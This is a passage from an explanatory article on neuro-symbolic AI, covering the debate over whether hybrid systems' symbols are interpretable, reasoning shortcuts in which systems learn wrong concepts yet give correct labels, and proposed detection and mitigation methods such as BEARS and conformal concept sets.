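Zhi-Xuan also distinguished two kinds of interpretability that Wentworth's post treats together. A model has "structural" interpretability if people can follow how its parts fit together, and "naming" interpretability if the parts have informative names. Machine-written programs often have poor names, but Zhi-Xuan thought language models could help supply better ones, as they already do for deliberately obscured code. Byrnes doubted that either kind of interpretability would hold for a model of the whole world, which might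 be a billion times more complicated than a program for handwritten characters. Zhi-Xuan accepted that automatic program writing was still at an early stage.

Later writers have continued this dispute about scale. *Research Agenda*, a proposal for building readable models of the world, argues that such models must be possible because people can already interpret their own. One objection, raised in a discussion of the proposal, is that experienced people mostly can't put what they know into symbols. The reply is that every human concept and train of thought is a readable piece of a world model. Even if this is right, it shows only that some parts are readable. *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology* describes the practical difficulty that pushing a neural network gently towards symbolic programs barely changes it, while pushing it hard cripples it.

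Wentworth's first premise holds despite all these replies. A symbol's name is no evidence of what it means, however natural it sounds, and a hybrid's developer has to justify the name some other way. But his conclusion doesn't follow, because it assumes that interpretation is only matching parts to things in the world. Someone who doesn't know what G1 means can still see that the car stops whenever G1 is certain, tell whether the rule or its inputs caused an error, and change the rule. The symbolic structure doesn't establish what the concepts mean, but it shows the reader which two to investigate, rather than leaving thousands of neurons to identify.

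### Does grounding require interpretability research?

Wentworth applied his argument directly to hybrids in October 2022, in an exchange with the machine-learning researcher David Krueger. Krueger's *Cars and Elephants* (2022) questioned mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained network by working out what its internal parts do. He compared a neural network to an elephant and an engineered system to a car. In his analogy, someone who needs safe transport may do better to repair a broken car, whose parts they can replace, than to modify a working elephant.

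Wentworth replied that nobody has a car. Symbolic systems are more like the car in *The Flintstones*, a cartoon in which drivers power their cars with their legs. It looks like a real car only if the legs are out of sight. Similarly, a symbolic model seems to contain meanings, but people supply them when they read its labels.

Krueger answered that this was only loosely related to his point. Much interpretability research studies how a network uses its concepts in a larger algorithm, which Wentworth's argument doesn't cover. Krueger was also comparing interpretability research with neuro-symbolic methods, which can enforce useful properties such as modularity, the division of a system into separate parts.

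Wentworth partly agreed. He supported grounding symbols with neural networks and building readable logic on top. But he argued that developers can't just train a network to output certain symbols and assume the symbols have the intended meaning, because training often produces something other than what developers wanted. They need to find the right structures inside the network and connect the symbols to those, which requires interpretability research. Modularity is of limited use if nobody knows what the messages between modules mean.

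Krueger thought "interpretability" could mean three things in the claim that grounding symbols requires it. If it means the methods researchers currently use, he doubted that grounding requires them. If it means understanding a system well enough to be justifiably confident in its symbols, grounding doesn't strictly require that either, since the symbols could be well grounded without anyone having good reason to believe it. If it just means having well-grounded symbols, the claim is true by definition.

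The second case matters most for someone who has to rely on a trace. They need good reason to believe that "red light" means red light. Krueger suggested that such a reason could come from a principled understanding of how to train systems to ground symbols properly, from experiments, or from either combined with mechanistic interpretability. For the dashcam system, developers might test the front end on streets with a red light but no pedestrian, and on streets with a pedestrian but no light. If each concept responds only to the thing it names, in many kinds of weather and traffic, the developers have some reason to trust the names without examining the network's weights.

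Wentworth's worry still applies to conditions that the developers didn't test. A concept could work correctly in every test photograph but respond to something else in a place with unfamiliar traffic lights. Looking inside the network might reveal this in advance if the methods were good enough, but researchers disagree about how good they are. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that in March 2025 Google DeepMind researchers gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, their leading method for finding meaningful features inside a network. A month later Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for more work on mechanistic interpretability and predicted something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years.

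Krueger wrote that none of his own alternatives, alone or combined, would clearly give as much confidence as people would like. In a follow-up post, *mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering*, he argued that people may be unable to comprehend a complete explanation of a very complex system, and that this may be the main obstacle both for engineers who build a system from understood parts and for researchers who take apart a trained network.

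## How can correct answers come from wrongly learned symbols?

Wentworth warned that a network trained to output certain symbols may use them to represent something other than what its developers meant. Researchers have formalized this problem for hybrids that learn only from correct answers. In a reasoning shortcut, a system follows its rules and predicts the correct labels, but from wrongly grounded concepts. For some tasks, no amount of data rules out shortcuts.

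### Two sums and sixty readings

A shortcut is easiest to see in the standard demonstration for hybrids, adding two handwritten digits. The training labels give only the sums. Marconato and colleagues reduce the task to two training examples: a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. The front end reads each image separately.

These examples require only that the readings of "4" and "5" add up to 9 and that the readings of "3" and "2" add up to 5. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 (0 and 9, 1 and 8, and so on) and six add up to 5, so 10 × 6 = 60 assignments fit the data, only one of which is correct. A system could instead read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. It would get both sums right, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5, while misreading every digit. Its training error would be as low as that of a system that reads every digit correctly, so the training objective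 does not favour the correct reading.

Extra examples help if they are the right ones. "0 and 0 make 0" fixes the reading of 0, because no other digit added to itself gives 0. "0 and 1 make 1" then fixes the reading of 1. But neither example involves 2, 3, 4 or 5, so the same 60 assignments remain for those digits. Marconato and colleagues instead add "5 and 5 make 10" and "5 and 3 make 8". The first fixes 5, and therefore 4, because those two must add up to 9. The second fixes 3, and therefore 2. This leaves one of the 60 assignments.

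A training set with every pair of digits includes each digit paired with itself, so it determines how all ten digits must be read. Complete data is therefore enough for this task if the front end reads the images one at a time.

### Why complete data can fail

The dashcam system can learn the wrong concepts even from complete data. Suppose its developers collect images showing a red light, a pedestrian, both or neither, each labelled with the right action. The front end has to classify "neither" correctly, because it is the only combination labelled "go". The other three are all labelled "stop", so the front end can classify each of them as any of the three without causing an error. So 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings produce the right action for every image, and 26 of them are shortcuts. The table compares the correct mapping with two of the shortcuts.

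| In the street | Correct reading | Swapped | Everything is a red light | Action in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | neither | neither | neither | go |
| red light | red light | pedestrian | red light | stop |
| pedestrian | pedestrian | red light | red light | stop |
| both | both | both | red light | stop |

The count assumes that the front end takes the whole image as input, so its "red light" output can depend on pedestrians. Unlike a pair of digit images, a dashcam image doesn't come in separate parts for each concept.

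More varied data can expose spurious correlations, a more familiar problem in machine learning. For example, a network that diagnoses disease from a label printed on the x-ray will fail on x-rays without the label. But the shortcuts in the table make no errors on any street, so no test of the car's actions under the original rule would reveal them.

The front end's confidence doesn't reveal wrongly learned symbols either. When a street with a pedestrian is labelled only "stop", the label doesn't settle which concept is present. A front end that reflected this uncertainty would divide its probability between the readings that mean "stop", for example 0.5 for "red light only" and 0.5 for "pedestrian only". Most hybrids can't express this, because they treat the concepts as independent. If each concept independently has a probability of 0.5, the probability of "stop" is only 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 =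 0.75. For "stop" to reach 1, at least one concept must reach 1, so training pushes the front end towards certainty about a concept that the labels leave open. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) cites a general result from 2025 that the independence assumption prevents systems from representing this kind of uncertainty correctly.

### The general result

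The same problem arises whenever the rules map several combinations of concepts to one label. Most hybrids train by maximum likelihood, which makes the correct labels as probable as possible but cannot identify the right concepts in these cases, even with infinite data.

Marconato and colleagues prove this with a simple construction. Two combinations, A and B, lead to the same label. One front end reads every image correctly, and a second differs only in outputting B for images that show A. The rules give the same labels for both front ends, so both make the training labels equally probable, no matter how many images are added.

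The proof makes two main assumptions. One is that the true concepts and the rules determine the correct label, so nothing else in the image matters for it. The other is that the front end can learn any mapping from images to concepts. Real networks are more limited, and developers can exclude some shortcuts by limiting them further.

Counting shortcuts takes two more assumptions. Each image must show one definite combination of concepts, which rules out a street so foggy that nobody could say whether it contains a pedestrian. Each combination must also have exactly one correct label. Under assumptions of this kind, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, count the mappings from true to predicted combinations that give the right label for every combination in the training data. All of them except the correct one are shortcuts. If the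 training data contains every combination and the front end can learn any mapping, the count becomes a product:

number of shortcuts = Π n(y)^n(y) − 1

Here n(y) is the number of concept combinations that lead to label y, and the product runs over all labels. The stop rule has one combination for "go" and three for "stop", which gives 1¹ × 3³ − 1 = 26.

| Task | Combinations for each label | Mappings with perfect labels |
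|---|---|---|
| Two yes-or-no concepts, with a different label for each combination | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| The stop rule | 1, 3 | 27 |
| Whether three bits contain an odd number of 1s | 4, 4 | 65,536 |
| The sum of two digits, with both images read together | from 1 to 10 | about 5 × 10⁷⁸ |
| Going forward or stopping, under the rules for a real driving dataset | 1, 7, 280 | about 10⁶⁹¹ |

The first task has no shortcuts because each label corresponds to only one combination of concepts. In most practical tasks, as in the driving dataset, there are far more concept combinations than labels.

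Choosing a different kind of hybrid doesn't reduce the number of shortcuts. When the front end predicts concepts with certainty, DeepProbLog, abductive learning and logic tensor networks all derive the same label from them, so they share the same shortcuts. Networks trained with semantic loss can also learn these shortcuts.

Bortolotti and colleagues proved in 2025 that if a task has no shortcuts of the kind counted here, a system that reaches maximum likelihood must have learned the right concepts. Marconato and colleagues explain that this also requires the inference layer to assign its answer a lower probability when the front end splits its probability between two combinations with different labels than when it puts all its probability on one. DeepProbLog meets this condition.

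### From label errors to concept errors

These results apply to perfectly trained systems with unlimited data. Other researchers have used statistical learning theory to study how much we can infer about errors in the concepts from a low error rate on labels. Marconato and colleagues review three such results.

Yang and colleagues (2024) start by counting how many concept combinations a label rules out on average. With the stop rule, "go" rules out three of the four combinations, but "stop" rules out only one. If half the images have each label, the average is two. The maximum is three, which would leave a single combination for every label. They proved that whenever the average is below the maximum, some front end has no label error but unlimited concept error. The concept error can be unlimited because their measure penalises a mistake more heavily the more confident it is.

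Wang and colleagues (2023) reached a more hopeful result for tasks like digit addition, where one network reads each part of the input separately. Their condition is that when all parts of an input have the same value, different values must give different labels. Addition meets this condition because 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on have different sums. A rule for whether two bits differ does not, because the answer is "no" for both 0, 0 and 1, 1. The network could therefore read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 and still get every label right.

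If a task passes, concept errors shrink as label errors shrink, though more slowly. For two digits, the bound on the concept error is proportional to the square root of the label error, so a 1% label error could still come with a concept error of around 10%, depending on the constant. This result also depends on repeated values appearing in training. The two-example version of digit addition has no repeated values and allows 59 shortcuts.

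He and Li (2025) proved that labels are enough to learn the concepts if and only if exactly one mapping satisfies all the constraints from the rules and the data. If several mappings do, the concept error that remains after unlimited training depends on how much they disagree. A model may therefore still learn some concepts correctly in a task with many shortcuts, if all of those mappings identify these concepts correctly.

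### Do trained systems learn shortcuts?

Training may not find a shortcut even when one exists in theory. Marconato and colleagues tested this in 2023 with three designs: DeepProbLog, semantic loss and logic tensor networks. They began with two tasks whose training data contained every combination of concepts, and trained each design until they had 30 models with nearly perfect likelihood.

In the task with three bits, every model of every design learned a shortcut, even though the network's input was the three true bits and it could have copied them. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) also found shortcuts when DeepProbLog learned this task. In digit addition, when the networks read both images together, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models, 82.9% of the semantic-loss models and all the logic tensor networks learned shortcuts. When the networks had to read each part separately, no model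 in either task learned a shortcut.

Separate reading was not enough when the training data left out some combinations. The next table gives F1 scores for labels and concepts on new test images. F1 combines how often a system's answers are right with what share of the true cases it finds, and 100 is perfect.

| Task | System | Labels | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of two even or two odd digits | DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
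| | Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| | Logic tensor network | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Three sums with the digits 0 to 3 | DeepProbLog | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| | Semantic loss | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| | Logic tensor network | 67.4 | 0.0 |
| Real driving scenes | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |

The even and odd task used the sums 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8, together with 1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9. No even digit appeared with an odd one. A system can get all these sums right while misreading every digit, if it reads 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 1, 3, 5, 5 and 7, and reads 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 as 2, 4, 4, 6 and 8. The trained systems had concept scores near zero, meaning they misread almost every digit, although two of the three designs scored above 98 on the sums.

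Besides the correct reading, the task with three sums (0 + 1, 0 + 2 and 1 + 3) allows only one shortcut, which reads 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4. The semantic-loss models scored 99.5 on labels and 0.0 on concepts, averaged over ten runs, so they consistently learned the shortcut. Having few possible shortcuts therefore does not guarantee that a model will learn the correct reading. The other two designs also scored zero on concepts, but they made many label errors too, so they are less clear examples of a shortcut.

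The driving scenes came from BDD-OIA, a dataset of frames from real driving videos with four possible actions and 21 yes-or-no concepts. When DeepProbLog also trained on the correct concepts, its concept score rose from 39.4 to 60.5, but its action score fell from 71.4 to 68.2. Developers who chose between the two versions by action score alone would have picked the one with worse concepts.

This is weaker evidence than the digit experiments. With an action score of 71.4, the system is far from maximum likelihood, so its concept errors may not all be shortcuts in the strict sense. Some concepts may be hard to recognise, and the dataset's annotations for left turns are poor. The 21-point gap between 39.4 and 60.5 is therefore a better estimate of the harm from training on labels alone than the gap between 39.4 and 100. For some actions, DeepProbLog gave every scene the same concept reading,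 a pattern typical of shortcuts.

Bortolotti and colleagues released rsbench in 2024 so that others could run such tests. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* describes it as a suite of adjustable tasks affected by shortcuts, with formal procedures for checking whether a task has them. One of its tools estimates the number of shortcuts before anyone trains a model. Listing all the mappings soon becomes impossible as concepts are added, because two yes-or-no concepts have 256 possible mappings, three have almost 17 million, and four have more than 10¹⁹. The tool instead encodes the requirements as a logical formula with one solution for each mapping that meets them, then estimates the number of solutions with an approximate solver.

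The suite also measures concept collapse, the share of possible combinations that the front end never outputs. The shortcut that treats everything as a red light outputs only two of the four combinations, so its collapse is 0.5. Low collapse doesn't show that the concepts are right, because the swapped shortcut outputs all four combinations and so has a collapse of 0, the same as the correct reading.

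*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025), which tests a remedy on rsbench tasks, states that even state-of-the-art hybrids can learn shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Umili and colleagues in which a game-playing agent had to reach a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before going to a door. The agent could mistake each object for the other without losing any reward. Marconato and colleagues also mention Stein and colleagues' finding that large models prompted to produce both concepts and a program can invent badly grounded symbols and still answer accurately. The theory doesn't yet cover this case because the rules aren't fixed in advance.

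Most of this evidence comes from benchmarks, some of which researchers built to allow shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to measure how often shortcuts occur in real applications.

### When the system also learns its rules

So far the rules have been correct and fixed, but some hybrids learn their rules from data. Concept bottleneck models, for example, learn the function from concepts to predictions. Without correct concepts to train on, these systems can learn wrong concepts, wrong rules or both, in a combination that still gives correct labels. Bortolotti and colleagues called this a joint reasoning shortcut in 2025.

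Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with a system that has to decide whether the sum of two digits is odd. Its training pairs are two even digits, two odd digits, or an odd digit followed by an even one. The system could map every even digit to 0 and every odd digit to 1, and learn to subtract the second from the first. This gives 0, 0 and 1 for the three kinds of pair, which are the right answers if 1 means "odd". For an even digit followed by an odd one, a combination absent from the training data, it gives −1, which is not a valid answer. Someone inspecting the system would find a short, readable rule unrelated to the intended one.

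Learning the rules also increases the number of possible shortcuts. With the stop rule fixed, 27 mappings give perfect labels. If the dashcam system can learn any rule that assigns "stop" or "go" to the four combinations, 216 pairs of mapping and rule give perfect labels. Some of these pairs are harmless because they only swap the names of the combinations and adjust the rule to match. A person with a few labelled images could restore the right names. In other pairs, the front end has merged different combinations, and renaming can't separate them.

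Training on the correct concepts reduces the problem but doesn't always solve it. If the training data contains no even digit followed by an odd one, a system that reads every digit perfectly can still learn a rule that fails on such pairs. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* reports a counterpart to the positive result for fixed rules: if a task has no joint shortcuts with definite concept readings, it has no joint shortcuts at all, and the system can learn the intended solution.

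### What survives, and what doesn't

A shortcut leaves two of a hybrid system's advantages intact. On data like its training data, the system's labels can be as accurate as those of a system with correct concepts. The labels also follow the rules if the system applies them at run time, because the inference layer derives each label from whatever concepts it receives. Marconato and colleagues conclude that shortcuts don't matter in applications where labels only need to be accurate and comply with the rules.

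Wrongly learned symbols do matter to anyone who reads the explanation. Suppose the dashcam system treats everything as a red light, and a pedestrian steps into an otherwise empty street. The car correctly stops, but the trace lists a red light as the reason. Someone who compared the trace with the photograph would notice the mistake, but nobody has an obvious reason to do so when the answer is right. In the green cylinder case, the researchers examined the symbols because the answer was wrong.

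Shortcuts also undermine the advantage of editable rules. In an example from 2023, Marconato and colleagues imagine that developers reuse the front end in an autonomous ambulance and add an exception that lets the vehicle go through a red light in an emergency if there is no pedestrian. The new rule is correct, and the front end has a perfect record in the old car. But when a pedestrian appears during an emergency, the front end outputs "red light" but not "pedestrian", so the exception applies and the ambulance drives on towards the pedestrian.

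With the swapped shortcut, the ambulance would also wait at every red light on an empty street, because the front end would detect a pedestrian there. Of the 26 shortcuts, 15 make the ambulance drive on in at least one situation with a pedestrian. Dangerous shortcuts are therefore not rare, though this proportion isn't the probability of an accident, since training doesn't select shortcuts at random.

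Adding concepts can lead to more wrongly learned symbols. If developers train the same front end to recognise stop signs, with a rule that the car must stop for them, the front end may learn to classify stop signs as red lights. Developers can't detect this mistake from the labels either, because both concepts lead to "stop".

Wrongly learned symbols also affect formal verification. Engineers may want to prove that a vehicle always stops when there is a pedestrian on the road, but they can't define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. In neural-symbolic verification, a trained front end, often from a third party, supplies the definition. The engineers translate this front end into logic and use an automated reasoning tool to check whether the vehicle's control system has the property. The result applies to images that activate the "pedestrian" concept, which may not be the images that show pedestrians.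 Marra and colleagues make the more general point that a model may provably satisfy its formal specification without doing what the user intended.

The front end that treats everything as a red light is an extreme case, because it never outputs "pedestrian". If engineers define "pedestrian" by this front end's output, no image counts as showing one, so the statement "the vehicle stops whenever there is a pedestrian" is true of every vehicle. The tool could correctly prove it for the ambulance that drives on towards pedestrians.

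## Can wrongly learned symbols be found and corrected?

Developers can easily find a wrongly learned concept if they have images with correct concept labels to compare with the front end's output. They usually lack such labels, so researchers have also looked for checks that work without them.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* describes a check, done before training, of whether exactly one mapping of concepts satisfies the rules and training examples. The check gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas the rsbench tool estimates the number of shortcuts. The paper traces shortcuts to symmetries. The sums 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 have no digit in common, so the reading of one pair can change without affecting the other. Shortcuts can remain even when the examples link all the digits. In clock arithmetic, for example, moving every hour forward by one leaves the differences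 between hours unchanged.

Marconato and colleagues suggest training several systems until each predicts the labels accurately, then checking whether their concepts agree. If a task has no shortcuts, systems that fit the labels perfectly must agree on the concepts, so disagreement suggests that the task has shortcuts. But agreement doesn't guarantee that the concepts are correct. In the task with three sums, the semantic-loss models misread the digits in the same way in run after run, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem.

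### Removing shortcuts

The training sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 allow 60 readings of the four digits. Most remedies add a requirement that excludes some of the wrong readings. The table shows how many readings remain if the front end reads each image separately and training works perfectly.

| Added requirement | Readings left |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Different digits must get different readings | 36 |
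| The system must also say whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| The system must also give the product | 4 |
| The system must give the product and say whether the first digit is larger | 1 |
| The 4 and the 3 have correct concept labels | 1 |

The most direct remedy is to label concepts and penalize the front end during training when it gets a labelled one wrong. Two labelled digits are enough here, because the sums then fix the other two, but this depends on the front end reading each image separately. A front end that reads a whole street scene at once could learn the labelled combinations of concepts and still misread the rest. Marconato and colleagues warn that developers may then have to label every combination.

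Training may also fail to find the right reading even when the labels determine it. In 2023 Marconato and colleagues tested three remedies on sums of two even or two odd digits. These sums link the even digits to one another and the odd digits to one another, so in theory correct labels for one even and one odd digit would determine all ten. The table gives the concept scores, out of 100.

| Added in training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor network |
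|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Concept labels and reconstruction | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Concept labels and entropy | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

With concept labels alone, the logic tensor networks still misread almost every digit, even though they score 98.1 on the sums. Marconato and colleagues treat a concept score below about 95 as a sign of a shortcut. Only three results in the table exceed that threshold, and all three come from combining concept labels with entropy. Semantic loss never exceeds it, probably because its separate layer for predicting the sums makes it easier to get them right from wrong digits.

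The entropy remedy rewards the front end for using all concept values about equally often across a batch of images. It takes little compute and discourages the front end from labeling everything a red light. But nobody has proved that it reduces the number of shortcuts, and when some concepts really are rare, it rewards the front end for predicting them too often.

Reconstruction adds a second network that redraws the image from the concepts, together with information about style such as handwriting. If the front end reads both 4 and 6 as 5, the concept no longer determines which digit the second network should draw. Reconstruction therefore penalises merged concepts but not swapped ones. In the even-and-odd task, 36 readings fit the sums, and only two keep all ten digits distinct. One is correct, and the other reads 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3, and 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 as 6, 8, 0, 2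 and 4. Reconstruction can't distinguish the two, which may be why it achieved so little alone. It is also impractical for street scenes, where the network would need to separate each pedestrian from the background before redrawing them.

#### A second task or another rule

Developers can also train the front end on several tasks that use the same concepts, but the choice of tasks matters. Training it to judge whether the first digit is larger rules out reading 3 and 2 as 1 and 4, but not as 4 and 1. Training on the product is more informative, but the sum and product together still leave three wrong readings of the four digits, because sums and products are the same in either order. For example, a system that swaps 4 and 5 still gets a sum of 9 and a product of 20. Marconato and colleagues incorrectly state that the two tasks leave only the correct reading.

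The 2023 experiment avoided this problem because its training pairs overlapped: 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. The sum and product identify each pair. Only 0 appears in both of the first two pairs, so it can be identified first, and the other digits can then be worked out from their pairs. Concept scores rose from 0.0 when systems learned only the sum to at least 98.3 when they learned both the sum and the product.

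A second task could help the dashcam system too. Suppose its developers also trained it on the right actions for an ambulance in an emergency, which may pass a red light if there is no pedestrian. An empty street with a red light would then require different actions from a street with a pedestrian. Only four of the 27 mappings that satisfy the stop rule would also fit the ambulance's actions, and none of them misses a pedestrian. These four differ only in whether they report the light correctly when a pedestrian is present. However, developers would need a second set of labelled actions and would have to find a task that separates the right concepts.

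Editing the rules can sometimes correct wrongly learned symbols without new labels. Marconato and colleagues suggest adding a rule that a red light and a green light can't appear together. If the front end recognises green lights, this rule stops it from mistaking a pedestrian for a red light when the traffic light is green, but only if the training images include pedestrians at green lights. The front end could still mistake a red light for a pedestrian, because that doesn't violate the rule. Addition can't be corrected this way, because any change to its rule would make it a different operation.

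#### Examples, separate objects and the driving data

Prototypes reduce the number of labels developers need. Developers label a few examples of each concept, and the front end classifies a new input by how close it is to the average of each concept's labelled examples in the network's internal representation. According to Marconato and colleagues, Andolfi and Giunchiglia proved that one labelled example per concept can remove as many shortcuts as full concept labels, provided that the concepts form separate clusters. Separate clusters are more plausible for digits than for crowded streets. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) reports that existing methods of this kind need a new hand-designed training objective for each task.

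Some remedies change the architecture instead. Processing each object separately eliminated shortcuts in the complete digit tasks, but in a street scene the system must first find the objects. Developers can mark them by hand, which is expensive, or use an object detector, which makes its own mistakes. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) connected each network output to exactly one logical symbol. They report significantly fewer shortcuts on variants of the digit tasks than with earlier methods that pass on a spread of probabilities.

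The results on real driving scenes were more modest. The entropy remedy raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 48.1 and its action score from 71.4 to 72.1. Adding concept labels as well brought the concept score to 61.7 but lowered the action score to 68.3. The labels didn't help with left turns, because annotators had often marked the relevant concepts as absent when they were present.

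Developers with a small budget can label the distinctions that matter most. Marconato and colleagues point out that confusing a pedestrian with a red light is often worse than confusing a red light with a stop sign. Current methods mostly count shortcuts as if they were equally harmful. Many of the remedies stop helping when the system learns its rules as well as its symbols.

### Making ambiguous concepts visible

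If developers can't remove every shortcut, they can try to make the system uncertain about the affected concepts. Researchers call such a system "shortcut-aware". It should be confident about the concepts that the training data determines and uncertain about the others, without losing accuracy on the labels.

In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) train several front ends that get the labels right in different ways, then average their outputs to show which concepts are uncertain. Suppose one front end classifies both pedestrians and red lights as red lights, and another classifies both as pedestrians. For a street with a pedestrian, both give "stop" with certainty, so their average does too, but it assigns a probability of only 0.5 to each of "red light" and "pedestrian". If both recognise green lights correctly,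 the average stays confident about those. A single front end that treats concepts as independent can't be this uncertain about the two concepts and still be certain of "stop".

BEARS trains the front ends one after another. Each is trained to predict labels accurately, to make concept predictions that differ from the average of the ensemble so far, and to spread probability over several concepts. In theory, covering every ambiguity could require one front end for every mapping that gives perfect labels, which is far too many to train for the driving dataset. In the experiments, five to ten were enough for a large improvement, although each one adds training time.

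The researchers measured calibration error, the average gap between a system's confidence and its accuracy. A system that is 90% confident but right only 30% of the time has an error of 0.6. One test used digit sums that determine how to read 0 but not how to read 1, 2, 3 or 4.

| Task and system | Concept calibration error before | With BEARS |
|---|---|---|
| Digit sums, DeepProbLog | 0.69 | 0.37 |
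| Digit sums, semantic loss | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Digit sums, logic tensor network | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Driving scenes, DeepProbLog | 0.84 | 0.58 |

BEARS made the systems uncertain about every digit except 0, which is the right pattern. An ordinary ensemble, which isn't specifically designed to find conflicting concepts, only reduced DeepProbLog's error to 0.64 on the digits and 0.79 on the driving scenes. But an error of 0.58 is still large, so a driver or engineer couldn't assume the concept probabilities were accurate. On the digit sums, the calibration error for DeepProbLog's labels also rose from 0.02 to 0.09.

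Knowing which concepts are uncertain can reduce the number of labels needed. On a task with coloured shapes, Marconato and colleagues began with ten labelled red squares and then requested labels for the objects whose concepts were most uncertain. With BEARS, concept accuracy exceeded 90% after 50 requests. Plain DeepProbLog levelled off at about 75%, no better than choosing objects at random, because its confidence barely indicated which concepts were wrong.

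Uncertainty can also prevent a bad decision. Suppose the ambulance used both front ends described above. When a pedestrian appeared, one would lead to "go" and the other to "stop". Averaging the two would give 0.5 for each action, and engineers could make the ambulance stop in such cases.

#### What later methods add

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, replace the ensemble with a single model that fills in concepts step by step. All the concepts start out hidden. For a street labelled "stop", the model might first reveal "red light", as "yes" half the time and "no" half the time. If it reveals "no", it can then make "pedestrian" certain, because the later prediction takes the earlier one into account. Every completed combination leads to "stop", yet the model hasn't committed itself to one concept. Marconato and colleagues report that this method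 matches or improves on BEARS in calibration and in concept accuracy on unfamiliar data.

Probabilities are hard for many users to interpret, so *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) presents COCOCO, a method that outputs sets of plausible concepts and labels instead. COCOCO chooses the sets so that they contain the truth at a specified rate, such as 95% of the time, then uses the rules to remove inconsistent members. Suppose the possible digits are 4 for one image and 6 or 7 for the other, and the possible sums are 10 and 12. COCOCO removes 7, because 4 + 7 = 11 is not a possible sum, and 12, because no possible pair of digits adds up to it.

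This needs some images with correct concept labels, to measure how much probability the front end usually gives to the true concept. If the front end is often confidently wrong, the sets must be larger to include the true concept, so a large set is a warning sign. The guarantee holds only on average over images like the labelled ones, so it doesn't cover one particular street or a city where the traffic lights look different.

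### Concept leakage

A correctly labelled concept can also carry information not covered by its name. Suppose a car uses a concept bottleneck model with a single concept, "pedestrian", and a learned layer that outputs the probability of braking early. The car should brake early on wet roads, but the model has no concept for them. The front end can still learn to output 0.61 for a pedestrian on a dry road and 0.64 for a pedestrian on a wet one. Both scores count as correct because they are above 0.5.

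The next layer can multiply the score by 200, subtract 125 to get z, and convert z to a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A score of 0.61 gives a z of −3 and a probability of 0.05, while a score of 0.64 gives a z of 3 and a probability of 0.95. The trace shows a pedestrian in both cases but not the wet road that made the difference, a problem called concept leakage.

Stronger training on concept labels pushes the pedestrian scores for wet and dry roads towards 1 but may not remove the difference between them. If the next layer multiplied scores of 0.991 and 0.994 by 2,000 and subtracted 1,985, it would get −3 and 3, which carry the same signal as before. The usual penalty for concept errors differs by only 0.003 between these two scores, so training does little to make them equal. This leakage also makes corrections unreliable. If someone sees 0.61 for an obvious pedestrian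 on a dry road and changes it to 1, the car will brake early as if the road were wet.

Hand-written rules leave less room for leakage. With no red light, the stop rule turns scores of 0.61 and 0.64 into "stop" probabilities of 0.61 and 0.64, so it can't magnify the difference. Developers of a model with a learned layer could round each score to 0 or 1 before passing it on. This would remove the effect of the wet road, but also legitimate doubt, such as a score of 0.6 for a shape in fog. Comparing accuracy with and without rounding is a useful test, although a drop could come from losing either kind of information.

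The 2023 driving experiments by Marconato and colleagues show why leakage is hard to detect from overall scores. When they trained the front end only on concept labels and then froze it, it scored 60.3 on concepts and 64.8 on actions. When they trained it on concepts and actions together, the action score rose to 68.2, while the concept score barely changed, at 60.5. The concept predictions may have carried extra information about the right action, or joint training may have improved the few concepts that matter most to the rules. The concept score can't distinguish these explanations because it is an average over 21 concepts. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* states that concept bottleneck models and their extensions remain prone to leakage when labels are scarce.

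### Symbols from pretrained models

Developers can also get concepts from large models trained on images and text from the internet, such as the one that listed the objects in the green cylinder example. With these models, they don't have to train a front end.

When a model receives a concept's name as part of its instructions, the name affects the output, unlike in a hybrid trained on answers. This connects the name to how people use those words in the model's training data, but it doesn't ensure that the model applies the name correctly.

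Stein and colleagues argue that pretrained models are the better source of symbols. These models aren't trained to make a particular program give the right answer, so their training doesn't reward that program's shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues suggest that pretraining also helps because matching huge numbers of images to captions probably forces a model to separate basic concepts such as colour and shape, much as concept labels and training on multiple tasks do.

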